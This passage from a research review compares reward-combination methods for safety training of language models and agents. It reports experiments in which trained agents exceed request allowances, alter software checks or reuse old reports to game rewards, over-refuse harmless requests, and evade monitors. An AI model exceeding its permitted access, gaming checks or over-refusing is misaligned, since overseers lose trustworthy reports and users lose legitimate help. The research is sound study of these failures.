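Separating the effect of the safety objective from that of the training method requires keeping the objective fixed and changing only the method. Niu and colleagues did this with GRPO, and most of the loss disappeared. Sun and colleagues did it with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, where projection recovered nearly all of Qwen's loss in instruction following and more than half of Llama's. On this evidence, most of the loss in mathematics, coding and general knowledge in models of this size comes from the training method. LIMO-32B's loss also supports this, since its safety did not improve.

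A smaller conflict remains even with projection. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected ordinary examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its other abilities but became less safe. The added examples ruled out more directions, including some that were useful for safety. This conflict may come from the method, which protects every output on those examples whether or not it affects the score, so the result gives only an upper limit on the loss caused by the objective itself.

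Over-refusal probably has more to do with the objective. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones that look similar. Over-refusal rose in all five of Fu and colleagues' models with both ThinkSafe and the on-policy method, even though both methods included harmless requests in training. Mathematics and coding benchmarks barely detect over-refusal, because their questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

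Tests of accuracy, refusals and answer quality can also miss damage to calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Young cites work by Hu and colleagues (2025) that extends the alignment tax to calibration, but the main results on projection and self-distillation cover only those three measures, so they would not show whether a model had become overconfident.

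## Language models: combining several rewards in one run

Most experiments in the previous section trained a model for safety alone and then tested its other abilities, but developers often train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, harmlessness and brevity, and give each a weight. With GRPO, these weights can be a poor guide to how strongly each reward affects the model.

### How GRPO distorts the weights

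GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and then normalises the totals, which discards the size of the differences between them. Suppose the office agent earns 1 for a correct report and 1 for staying within its permissions, and GRPO compares two attempts. If the totals are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are −1 and 1. If the totals are 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the advantages are the same. Liu, Dong and colleagues point out in *GDPO* (2026) that an attempt that earns both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than an attempt that earns one.

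The scale of each reward matters too. In one of their experiments, the reward for correctness runs from −3 to 3 and the reward for format is 0 or 1. A group of four answers with every combination of best and worst scores would look like this:

| Answer | Total reward | GRPO advantage | Sum of separately normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 4 | 1.15 | 2 |
| Correct, bad format | 3 | 0.82 | 0 |
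| Wrong, good format | −2 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Wrong, bad format | −3 | −1.15 | −2 |

With GRPO, correctness raises the advantage by 1.97 and good format raises it by 0.33. Format has a sixth of the influence of correctness, although both rewards have a weight of 1.

A reward's influence also changes as the model learns. Once every answer to a prompt has a good format, the format reward adds the same amount to each total and stops affecting the advantages.

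### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) reverses the order of the two steps. It normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards, as in the last column of the table. If reward k gives answer j the score r and has weight w, the answer's combined advantage is

$$A_j=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

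GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so they do not grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge. The rest of the method is GRPO's usual clipped update.

Separate normalisation gives rare violations more influence. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts at an expense report succeed, and one of the 8 used the payroll folder. With GRPO, that attempt falls below average only if the weight on violations exceeds 0.53. With GDPO, the weight only has to exceed 0.26, because one violation among 16 attempts lies 3.9 standard deviations from the mean. If there is one violation among 64 attempts and half still succeed, the thresholds are 0.51 for GRPO and 0.13 for GDPO. This helps a developer who wants to eliminate the last few violations, but it amplifies the checker's false alarms just as much.

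GDPO doesn't recover every difference between answers that is lost when the rewards are summed. Liu and colleagues give the example of three answers that each total 1, two by earning the first reward and one by earning the second. They write that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero, because the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 on the second.

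The first experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with five runs per method. On a public test of tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. It used the required format in 76.3% of answers with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. GDPO's gains were smaller for a model twice the size, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 points for format. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change other researchers had proposed for a different reason. With this change, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never produced the required format.

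The mathematics experiments used one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, all three models exceeded this limit more often on AIME than on any of the other four tests. The table shows the AIME results, where "too long" is the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
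| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GRPO and GDPO both lowered accuracy on AIME, but GDPO lowered it less. Across three models and five tests, GDPO led to fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher than GRPO's in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is a little too strong.

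Liu and colleagues also report that GDPO avoided a partial training collapse. With the smallest DeepSeek model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GDPO and GRPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, correctness kept rising and the longest answers kept getting shorter. The run lasted 500 steps, so the evidence of collapse comes only from about the last 100.

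Two other groups have since used GDPO as a baseline, with mixed results. In a tool-calling experiment in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the model used the right format in 93.8% of cases with GDPO and 64.4% with summed GRPO. But on three tests of helpfulness and safety, GDPO's average score was never higher than GRPO's. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports only a small advantage on the same kind of task, with GDPO scoring 5.17 for usefulness and 6.44 for harmlessness against GRPO's 5.11 and 6.41. Scores from two similar reward models probably vary by similar amounts, so normalising them separately would change little.

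### When one reward is easier to earn

Normalisation does not help when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Almost any answer can be made shorter, so the models in the mathematics experiments learned to shorten their answers first and became less accurate as a result. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length reward. Halving the weight changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than one percentage point with either method, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

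Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. It also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length began to work as intended, with each reduction producing more overlong answers.

Fang and colleagues' mathematics experiment supports this. They compared the lengths of correct answers only with those of other correct answers, and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the plain sum of the two gradients. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 65.5% to 66.0%, while the average answer shrank from 3,165 to 2,400 tokens. With the ordinary length reward, GRPO and GDPO shortened answers to about 1,570 and 1,390 tokens, but accuracy fell to 60.7% and 59.4%. Fang and colleagues' own method for coordinating the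 gradients reached 66.7%, so most of its lead over GRPO came from their change to the length reward.

For a safety reward, a developer would probably want to reverse the condition and give the task reward only in compliant runs. A successful report based on payroll data would then earn the office agent no more than a compliant failure. If the agent instead earned its compliance reward only when the report was correct, violations in failed attempts would not lower its reward.

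### How often usefulness and harmlessness conflict

The gradients of two rewards conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When the cosine is positive, a small step along either gradient improves both rewards.

Fang and colleagues measured this while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. One reward model scored usefulness and another harmlessness. Their method, ORPG (objective-wise reconciled policy gradient), computes the two gradients separately. It uses gradient projection to remove the opposing parts when the gradients conflict, and makes their lengths more equal when they agree, so that the longer one dominates less. For example, if one gradient is four times as long as the other and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, ORPG reduces the ratio of their lengths to about 3.5.

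| Training steps | Cosine, ORPG | Updates in conflict | Cosine, plain sum | Updates in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–33 | 0.66 | 0% | 0.69 | 0% |
| 34–66 | 0.58 | 0% | 0.62 | 0% |
| 67–100 | 0.27 | 19.1% | 0.52 | 0% |

The gradients conflicted in an average of 6.5% of updates with ORPG, all in the last third of training, and never conflicted with a plain sum of the gradients. For most of this run, training the model to be more useful also made it more harmless.

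The 6.5% is not a general rate of conflict, because it depends on when training stopped. On the Pareto frontier, no small step can improve both objectives, so two non-zero gradients must point in opposite directions. Early agreement therefore means that the model could still improve on both, and conflict should become more common as it approaches the frontier. This fits the measurements, in which conflicts appeared late in the runs with the highest rewards. The rate also depends on the prompts. General instructions rarely make a model choose between being useful and being harmless, and a dataset of borderline requests might produce more conflict.

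Fang and colleagues then tested the two parts of the method separately. Scores are averages over three test sets.

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| More equal lengths only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from adjusting gradients that already agreed. The gain is large for such a mild adjustment, but some of it could be reward hacking, because the same two reward models supplied the training rewards and the test scores, and this experiment had no KL penalty. Bai and colleagues guarded against reward hacking by checking their assistant with a second reward model. The results varied very little across three runs, but repeated runs can't reveal an error that the reward models make every time.

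### Methods that assume conflict

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method for training on objectives that conflict. It trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does, so it involves no reinforcement learning. RACO starts from the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients and adds a correction that favours the objective that would otherwise improve least. For the Qwen instruct model, the correction is 40% as long as the weighted sum.

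In an earlier method, CAGrad, the correction could override the developer's priorities. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on brevity, for example, the correction might be 30% quality and 70% brevity. RACO caps each share at the developer's weight, so quality stays at 0.3 and brevity falls from 0.7 to 0.2, which makes the correction 60% quality and 40% brevity. Chen and colleagues prove that training with this cap can settle only where the ordinary weighted loss is also flat. In theory, the correction therefore changes the path and speed of training without adding new points where it can settle.

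The main experiment used 92,858 examples, each containing two summaries of a Reddit post. Human judges had chosen the better summary, and the shorter one automatically won on brevity. In 60% of the examples, the judges had preferred the longer summary, so the two objectives conflicted. When the objectives were weighted unequally, the two baselines generally improved the more heavily weighted one and made the other worse, while RACO improved both.

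RACO's advantage was less consistent on safety data. With GPT-5.1 judging harmlessness first and helpfulness second, RACO's win rate was 79% in one comparison and 43% in another. It lost mostly to baselines that weighted harmlessness heavily and had lost much of their helpfulness, which this judge penalised only lightly.

The 60% counts pairs of answers with opposite labels, while the 6.5% counts updates in which the gradients, each averaged over many answers, opposed each other. The two figures also concern different objectives, and brevity and quality often conflict by definition. Where gradients mostly agree, correcting for conflict seems to add little. In Fang and colleagues' test, CAGrad without RACO's cap scored 5.18 for usefulness and 6.63 for harmlessness, slightly below the plain sum.

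### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang and colleagues argue that developers should not merge the rewards at all. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy for each reward and one negative policy, which learns to produce answers that fail on any of them. All the policies share a single network and differ only in a short learned prefix. At each token, PRISM combines their logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities:

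$$z=\alpha_1z_1+\alpha_2z_2-\gamma z^-$$

Here z₁ and z₂ come from the policies for the two rewards, and z⁻ comes from the negative policy. The weights satisfy α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1. The rule follows from the optimum under a KL penalty, where adding rewards amounts to multiplying policies.

Suppose that replies to a borderline request begin with either an answer or a refusal, and that a helpful policy starts with an answer 80% of the time and a harmless policy 30% of the time. If the negative policy is left out, combining these two with equal weights gives an answer 57% of the time. Weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness raise this to 72%. The developer can choose the weights after training and change them without retraining.

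Liang and colleagues tested this in a tool-calling task with three settings, which raised the weight on correctness, format or reasoning length. Each setting gave the best result on the measure it weighted more heavily. Safety may respond less smoothly to changes in its weight. Someone other than the developer might also lower a weight that can be adjusted after training, if they control how the model runs.

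PRISM's gains in usefulness and harmlessness over summed GRPO were small. On Alpaca, usefulness rose from 3.03 to 3.17 and harmlessness from 3.49 to 3.65. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses more on safety, usefulness rose from 4.79 to 4.86 and harmlessness from 6.34 to 6.36. The largest gain was on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where the overall score rose from 45.0 with GDPO to 62.7 with PRISM. Much of that gain came from better formatting. On the harder of the two science tests, the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 26% to 81%, but accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

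PRISM also learned in fewer steps. With three rewards in the tool-calling task, it came close to its best performance after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. However, three rewards require four policies, and the computation for each token grows in proportion, so PRISM may not need less computation overall.

### Over-refusal and the balance of rewards

When safety is weighted heavily, models typically fail by refusing too often, because refusing is an easy way to earn the safety reward. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in models that take both images and text. One test case shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, with a request to follow the instructions on the labels. Using either product alone is fine, but mixing them releases chlorine gas. The paper's method, SAFE-PRO, trains the model to ask what the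 user intends when an ambiguous request could be dangerous.

The reward weights safety at 1.0, a penalty for refusing harmless requests at 0.3, helpfulness at 0.2 and asking few questions at 0.05. Cai and colleagues mention that in early experiments that weighted safety and the refusal penalty roughly equally, the model swung between refusing too often and complying unsafely. They give no data on these runs.

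One possible explanation is that refusing everything and answering everything earned nearly the same reward, much like policies A and C at the weight where the best policy switches. Suppose that half of the requests are harmful and the model can't yet distinguish them from the rest. With the penalty weight also at 1.0, refusing everything earns an average of 0.5 and answering everything earns about 0.6, ignoring the reward for asking few questions. A slightly different mix of requests in each batch could tip the model from one to the other. With the final weights, refusing everything earns 0.85 and answering everything still earns about 0.6, so training favors caution while the model can't distinguish the requests.

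The same weights determine when a more discerning model should refuse a borderline request. If answering a harmless request earns the full helpfulness reward and avoids the penalty, refusing is better only when the chance of harm is above 33%. Without the penalty, the threshold falls to 17%.

Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with and without the penalty. Removing it raised over-refusal from 19.7% to 33.5% on a test of harmless but suspicious-looking requests. The rate before this training was 24.6%. Removing the penalty did not make the model safer, as the share of dialogues with ill-intentioned users that ended unsafely rose from 15.8% to 18.0% on their own test.

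### Competing rewards for reasoning and answers

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a model called SEAR with two opposing rewards on harmful requests, one for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and the other for giving a safe final answer. On harmless requests, it earned a reward for being helpful. They expected a model that had thought through the harmful reading of a request to be better at recognising a harmless one.

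The first version added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response with GRPO. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless requests and made the answers there less helpful. GRPO's reward normalisation would produce this pattern. Suppose four responses all have perfectly safe answers, and their reasoning scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for harmfulness. The safety reward is the same for all four, so it doesn't affect their advantages, and the response with the most harmful reasoning gets an advantage of 1.5.

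They then left out responses whose answers were already as safe as possible. This time the reasoning became less harmful, because the remaining training mainly rewarded safe answers, and safe answers tend to go with safe reasoning in the original model.

The version that worked gave the reasoning and the answer separate advantages. As in GDPO, each reward was normalised separately, but here each one also affected only its own part of the response. Reasoning on harmful requests became more harmful, though not uncontrollably so, and the answers stayed safe.

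Kim and Kumar combine resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests into one score between 0 and 1. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 with summed rewards and 0.892 with a reward for safe answers alone. The score is a quadratic mean, an odd choice for measuring balance because a model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that scored 70% on both measures.

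A separate test forced harmful sentences into the start of the model's reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, answers scored 0.901 for safety with SEAR, 0.894 with summed rewards and 0.869 with the safe-answer reward alone. OpenAI's moderation system supplied both these scores and the safety rewards used in training.

Training with opposed rewards tends to oscillate, so Kim and Kumar ran it four times and averaged the parameters of the four models. They did the same for the versions trained with other rewards, which keeps the comparison fair but hides how much single runs varied. The method also has a drawback that these scores don't measure. If training makes harmful reasoning routine, a developer would find it harder to detect bad intent by monitoring the model's reasoning.

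### Fixed, scheduled and adaptive weights

A fixed weight is simple to set and makes runs easy to compare. But its effect changes as the model learns, even with GDPO, because the spread of each reward changes. A fixed weight worked predictably for Liu and colleagues only after they stopped the model from earning the easy reward unless it also earned the hard one.

A scheduled weight changes at points the developer sets in advance. It could keep an easy reward from dominating early training, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of scheduling. Whether the weight should rise or fall depends on the starting model. An untrained robot may need a light penalty at first, while an unskilled office agent needs a heavy one. A conditional reward makes a similar adjustment without a schedule, because the model receives it more often as correct answers become more common.

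Adaptive weights change with the model's current state. ORPG recalculates the balance at every update, and its results did not depend much on its two settings. Across five combinations of these settings, usefulness ranged from 5.48 to 5.59 and harmlessness from 6.81 to 6.90, all above the GRPO and GDPO scores. But ORPG has to compute a separate gradient for each reward, and the developer gives up direct control over the final balance. A Lagrange multiplier also adapts, but it adjusts to meet a limit the developer has stated, which makes it easier to check whether training succeeded.

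Nearly all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and automated judges scored their safety and helpfulness. Bai and colleagues found that the conflict between the two was weaker in larger reward models. If that also holds for the assistants themselves, larger models may need these methods less.

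## Agents: when breaking a rule earns more reward

An agent that uses tools can face a sharper conflict between task performance and alignment than a chat model, because breaking a rule may be the most productive way to do its job. Shen built tasks where this is the case and trained the same model on them with and without a penalty for breaking rules.

### Tasks in which a violation always pays

In every task, a compliant run can reach the minimum goal, but some violating run earns more reward than any compliant run could. Shen confirmed this by carrying out one compliant run and one violating run through the agent's own tools, then comparing the violating run's reward with the best compliant reward or an upper limit on it.

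In the API task, the agent has a list of computing jobs and a deadline. It can run jobs locally or send requests to an external service, but its instructions limit the total requests it may make across all accounts. The tools don't enforce this limit, so the agent can exceed it and finish more jobs. Because the task reward measures finished work and the extra jobs are actually completed, exceeding the limit can earn more reward. Each restricted task is paired with an authorised version whose limit is high enough to allow the same requests.

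Shen trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO. One received only the task reward, and the other also received a penalty of 1 for any run that contained a violation. The tests covered 24 API tasks, with 48 runs on the restricted versions and 48 on the authorised ones.

| API task | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation (restricted) | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
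| Profitable violation (restricted) | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion (restricted) | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done (restricted) | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| Work done (authorised) | .834 | .999 | .965 |

A violation counts as profitable if the run earned more than any compliant run could. Safe completion means reaching the minimum goal without a violation. All three models reached the minimum goal in every restricted run, so the violations produced work that the task did not require.

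Good behaviour before training did not reliably predict good behaviour afterwards. The original model attempted nine API tasks four times each and never violated the allowance. After training on task reward alone, it violated the allowance in 32 of 36 attempts at the same tasks.

### The price of compliance

The authorised tasks give the cleanest measure of the alignment tax, because the two trained models differ only in the penalty. The penalty reduced the share of work done from .999 to .965, but preserved about four fifths of the gain from training. The loss was larger in the share of authorised runs where the model finished all the work, which fell from 97.9% to 89.6%.

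On restricted tasks the difference was 0.219, but much of this came from requests the task-trained model had no permission to make. A developer who wants the rule kept has already decided to give up that work. The model trained with the penalty did slightly more work than the original model and broke the rule much less often.

The penalty was also large compared with the reward the agent could gain by breaking the rule. In one example, the agent made 9 requests under the lower allowance and did 0.708 of the work, then made 17 under the higher one and did all of it. Making 17 requests under the lower allowance would have added about 0.29 to its reward, less than a third of the penalty.

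In the Validation task, the penalty prevented most of the damage that reward hacking did to the agent's repair work. The agent has to repair software and publish a report showing that the software passes its checks. The task reward depends on the report, so the agent can score well by altering the checks or reusing an old report. Before training, the model broke the rules in one of 48 restricted runs. After training on task reward alone, it broke them in all 48, and its actual repair performance on the authorised versions fell from .926 to .208. After training with the penalty, it committed no violations and its repair performance was .813, still lower than before training.

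### How much temptation the training data needs

If tempting tasks cause violations, a developer might mix in harmless ones. Shen gave two models the same amount of training on the same 64 tasks, using task reward alone. One was trained only on restricted versions of the tasks, while the other was trained on a mix of one quarter restricted and three quarters authorised versions.

On the restricted API tasks, the first model committed profitable violations in 81.3% of runs and the second in 18.8%. The second model also did slightly more work on authorised tasks (.999 against .983). Its overall violation rate was 29.2%, compared with 27.1% for the original model, so at this point it had learned nearly all of the skill with only a small increase in violations.

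The advantage did not last. After 128 updates with the 25% mixture, profitable violations reached 97.9% on the API task and 83.3% on Allocation, which involves spending a limited budget over several periods. The run had used 2,048 attempts, only about 512 of them on restricted tasks. The score on authorised API work had risen only to 1.000, so the extra training added many violations but almost no gain on that work. Models trained on 50% or 100% restricted tasks ended with 95.8% profitable violations on the API task.

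The share of tempting tasks therefore seems to affect how fast violations spread more than how common they eventually become. This makes sense because the authorised tasks also reward the agent for making many requests, and the task reward does not train it to stop sooner when the allowance is lower. Stopping training early would have helped in this experiment, but a developer watching only the task reward would not have known when to stop training.

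### Adding the penalty after the habit has formed

Shen also continued training a model that had already learned to violate the rules, either with task reward alone or with the penalty. On the API task, the model violated the rules in 91.7% of restricted runs after further training with task reward alone and in 70.8% after training with the penalty. On Allocation, the rates were 89.6% and 64.6%. Authorised work was nearly the same on the API task (1.000 without the penalty, .995 with it) and higher with the penalty on Allocation (.661 without, .767 with).

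Adding the penalty late reduced violations, but their rate stayed far above the 8.3% seen when the penalty applied from the start. The two experiments used different sets of test runs and may have involved different amounts of training, so the gap only roughly measures the effect of the delay.

GRPO may explain part of it, since the penalty has no effect in a group where every attempt breaks the rule. In one of the runs, Shen sampled eight attempts per task. At a violation rate of 91.7%, about half of the groups would contain only violations, compared with almost none at the original rate of 27.1%.

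### What carries over to new rules

Training with the penalty from the start taught the model more than how to follow one particular allowance. On 24 new API tasks with varied allowances and wording, the model committed profitable violations in 1 of 288 restricted runs, compared with 10 for the original model and 135 for the model trained on task reward alone. Shen then gave each account its own allowance, a type of rule that had not appeared in training. The penalty-trained model's count was 3 out of 96, compared with 15 for the original model and 75 for the task-trained one. When more was permitted, the penalty-trained model did almost as much work as the task-trained one, so it had not just learned to avoid the external service.

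A harder test used software-release tasks in which the owner changes the required evidence or withdraws an approval partway through. None of the models had trained on such tasks, and all of them completed the real work in every run. The original model committed no violations in 67.2% of runs. Training on the API and Allocation tasks lowered this rate to 53.1% with task reward alone and raised it to 89.1% with the penalty, so both effects carried over to the new tasks. When the tasks also included a vendor permission that the owner could revoke, the rates were 42.2% for the original model, 45.3% with task reward alone and 56.3% with the penalty.

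Transfer from Validation to Allocation was weaker. On new Allocation tasks, profitable violations occurred in 45.2% of runs by the task-trained model and 27.4% by the penalty-trained one. But the penalty-trained model broke the rules, profitably or not, in 39 of 62 runs, exactly as often as the original model. The penalty had stopped the habit of profitable rule-breaking from spreading, but it had not made the model more likely to respect a budget.

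### Rare harm that the average hides

Shen's penalty applies to every violation. When an agent is penalised only for causing harm, it is rarely penalised for many risky actions, because they usually do none. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary requests, such as deleting three old database tables. Usually nobody needs the tables, but occasionally they hold the only copy of recent prices. The agent can check first, but this takes a little extra work in every run.

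Suppose that acting at once earns 1 in 90% of cases and causes harm in the other 10%, while checking first always earns 0.85. If a harmful run earns −L, acting at once earns an average of

$$0.9-0.1L$$

Checking is better only if the penalty for harm, L, exceeds 0.5. If harm occurred in only 1% of cases, L would have to exceed 14.

Dong and colleagues argue that the average understates how much users dislike rare disasters. They model this with an exponential utility, which gives bad outcomes extra weight, and value a gamble at the guaranteed reward the user would find equally good. With the level of risk aversion they use, acting at once in this example is worth only about 0.75 even if L is zero, so the user would prefer the check.

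Their training method, TAP (tail-aware post-training), applies this idea to GRPO. It first normalises the rewards in the usual way, so that risk aversion does not fade as the rewards in a group become more alike. If z is the normalised reward and G the number of attempts, the new advantage is

$$A_i=1-G\,\frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}$$

The exponential puts most of the negative advantage on the worst attempts. Suppose that L is 0.3 and the agent makes 32 attempts, the group size that Dong and colleagues used. Four attempts check first, and three of the other 28 cause harm:

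| Attempt | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, no harm (25) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Checks first (4) | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Acts at once, harm (3) | −0.3 | −3.08 | −9.55 |

Under GRPO, the average advantage is slightly positive for acting immediately and slightly negative for checking. Under TAP, it is −0.14 for acting immediately and 0.98 for checking.

Raising the penalty works less reliably under GRPO. In the group shown in the table, no penalty could raise the advantage of checking above 0.32. In a group where nothing goes wrong, the four checks have the lowest rewards, and each gets an advantage of −2.65 whatever the penalty. One such group cancels the positive advantage from eight groups like the one in the table.

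Dong and colleagues tested this on SafeTask, their own collection of 1,295 tasks with hidden hazards. The table shows how often the agent caused harm when a hazard was present.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | GRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
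| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 96.8% | 56.9% |

GRPO's result is unsurprising, because Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting at once earned more on average. The result with the eightfold penalty is more informative, because the models still rarely checked even though checking should then have been the better choice on average. On a typical task, with an 8% chance of a hazard and a harm penalty of 0.70, multiplying the penalty by eight adds about 0.39 to the average loss from acting at once, which is more than the largest advantage acting at once had on any task (0.30). This suggests that GRPO's normalisation is a large part of the problem, along with the small number of checks the models could learn from.

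TAP did not leave much more work unfinished. When no hazard was present, it completed 94% to 99% of tasks, always within five points of GRPO. On a separate test with Qwen3-8B, in which customers sometimes withdrew a request at the last moment, the harm rate was 51.2% before training, 55.2% with GRPO and 3.1% with TAP. Completion rates were all low, but TAP's was the highest, at 20.0%.

TAP's effects on other abilities were mostly small, except that Gemma's accuracy at recognising when no available tool suited a request fell from 50.8% to 37.5%, while GRPO raised it to 54.2%. Caution can also reduce returns when rare losses are tolerable. In a simulation based on historical US returns, the policy trained with GRPO chose the stock market and earned an average of 12.2% a year, while the policy trained with TAP chose Treasury bills and earned 3.3%.

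TAP also needs harm to occur in most groups. In a group without harm, an attempt that includes a check scores lowest, and TAP discourages it more strongly than GRPO does. In the example with 32 attempts, each check in such a group would get an advantage of −6.87, and TAP would discourage checking overall if the chance of harm were below about 7%. Developers could get around this by making hazards more common during training, as Dong and colleagues did on CAPE-Bench, a test of unauthorised actions. They presented hazards in 40% of training episodes and reweighted the results to match a rate of 10%, and harm by Qwen3-8B fell from 31.2% to zero. On SafeTask they trained at the natural rates, which may be one reason TAP left so much harm. Nearly all of these results come from a single training run for each model and method.

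### Which step gets the credit

An office agent might take 20 harmless steps and then open the payroll folder. If the whole run gets a single penalty, ordinary GRPO makes all 21 steps less likely. In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in training a monitor. The monitor is a separate model that reads an agent's actions and decides before each one whether to let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the agent.

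If the monitor correctly lets eight actions pass and then misses a violation at the ninth, scoring the whole run penalises all nine decisions. Gu and colleagues instead compare each decision only with others sampled after the same history. The score depends on how close the harm is. Before any warning sign, only continuing earns a positive score. After a sign appears, asking scores best while an answer could still help. At the last moment when the harm is preventable, only stopping earns a positive score. They also give the steps that need intervention half of the total weight, so the many routine steps do not outweigh them.

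Researchers trained Qwen3-4B as a monitor using four ways of assigning credit. Missed violations are unsafe runs in which the monitor did not intervene in time.

| Credit assignment | Missed violations | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| One score per step, compared across the task | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| Same point, but credited with later results (GiGPO) | 38.3% | 79.7% |
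| Same point, credited with its own result | 26.4% | 70.1% |

Giving each step its own score but comparing decisions from different stages led to more missed violations than scoring the whole run. The new method missed the fewest violations but also interrupted the most safe runs. Its combined score for catching unsafe runs and leaving safe ones alone was 41.2, only slightly better than the 39.6 for whole-run scoring.

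The gain in stability was clearer. After 150 training steps, the complete StepSafe method's combined score varied less than half as much between evaluations as whole-run GRPO's, and less than a third as much as GiGPO's. Some of this stability may come from the complete method's second training signal, in which the monitor learns from a copy of itself that can see the correct annotations.

The balance between safety and usefulness still depended on the weight given to each kind of decision. When Gu and colleagues raised the reward for correctly continuing a run from 1 to 1.25, the complete monitor left 84.3% of safe runs alone, up from 80.0%, but the share of violations it missed also rose, from 27.6% to 32.4%.

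The same idea can apply to the acting agent. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalise the specific action that breaks a rule and normalise this penalty separately from the task reward. They study rules that do not determine whether the task succeeds, such as reading a file before changing it. On their simpler tasks, agents trained only on task success broke rules in nearly every episode, while adding the penalty nearly eliminated violations and kept success high. The full method also rewards compliant actions and starts with a few demonstrations of them, and the penalty was less reliable without these additions.

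On a harder test with real shell commands, the penalty cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success was 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without it, but this difference was within the variation between seeds. The agent trained with the penalty also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. When Li and Shi removed the task reward and left only a penalty, success fell to zero with every seed, because doing nothing avoids every penalty.

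### Why other task training left safety intact

Cho and colleagues found that training on mathematics and code largely preserved safeguards. Their formula allows for both that finding and the contrasting results above, because the change in safety depends on whether unsafe behaviour earns more reward.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 27% of runs and the KL coefficient is 0.1. If compliant and violating runs earn the same reward, the formula predicts the rate will stay at 27%. If violating runs earn 1 and compliant runs earn 0.7, the rate rises to 88%. Subtracting 1 from the reward of every violating run then reduces the rate to about 0.03%.

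The first case reasonably describes training on mathematics, while Shen and Dong and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that fit the second. Cho and colleagues suggest that well-designed verifiable rewards can keep success and safety independent. Checking the work accurately is not enough to do this, since Shen's API reward measured real work correctly and the model still learned to exceed its allowance.

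### Small models and constructed tasks

Shen's experiments show what happens when breaking a rule always earns more reward, but not how often real training tasks are like this. The experiments also check for violations exactly, whereas a developer may have to rely on a judge that misses some. The hazards in SafeTask are also artificial. A language model wrote the tasks, and for two of the three trained models every request ended by asking for as few tool calls as possible, which discourages checking.

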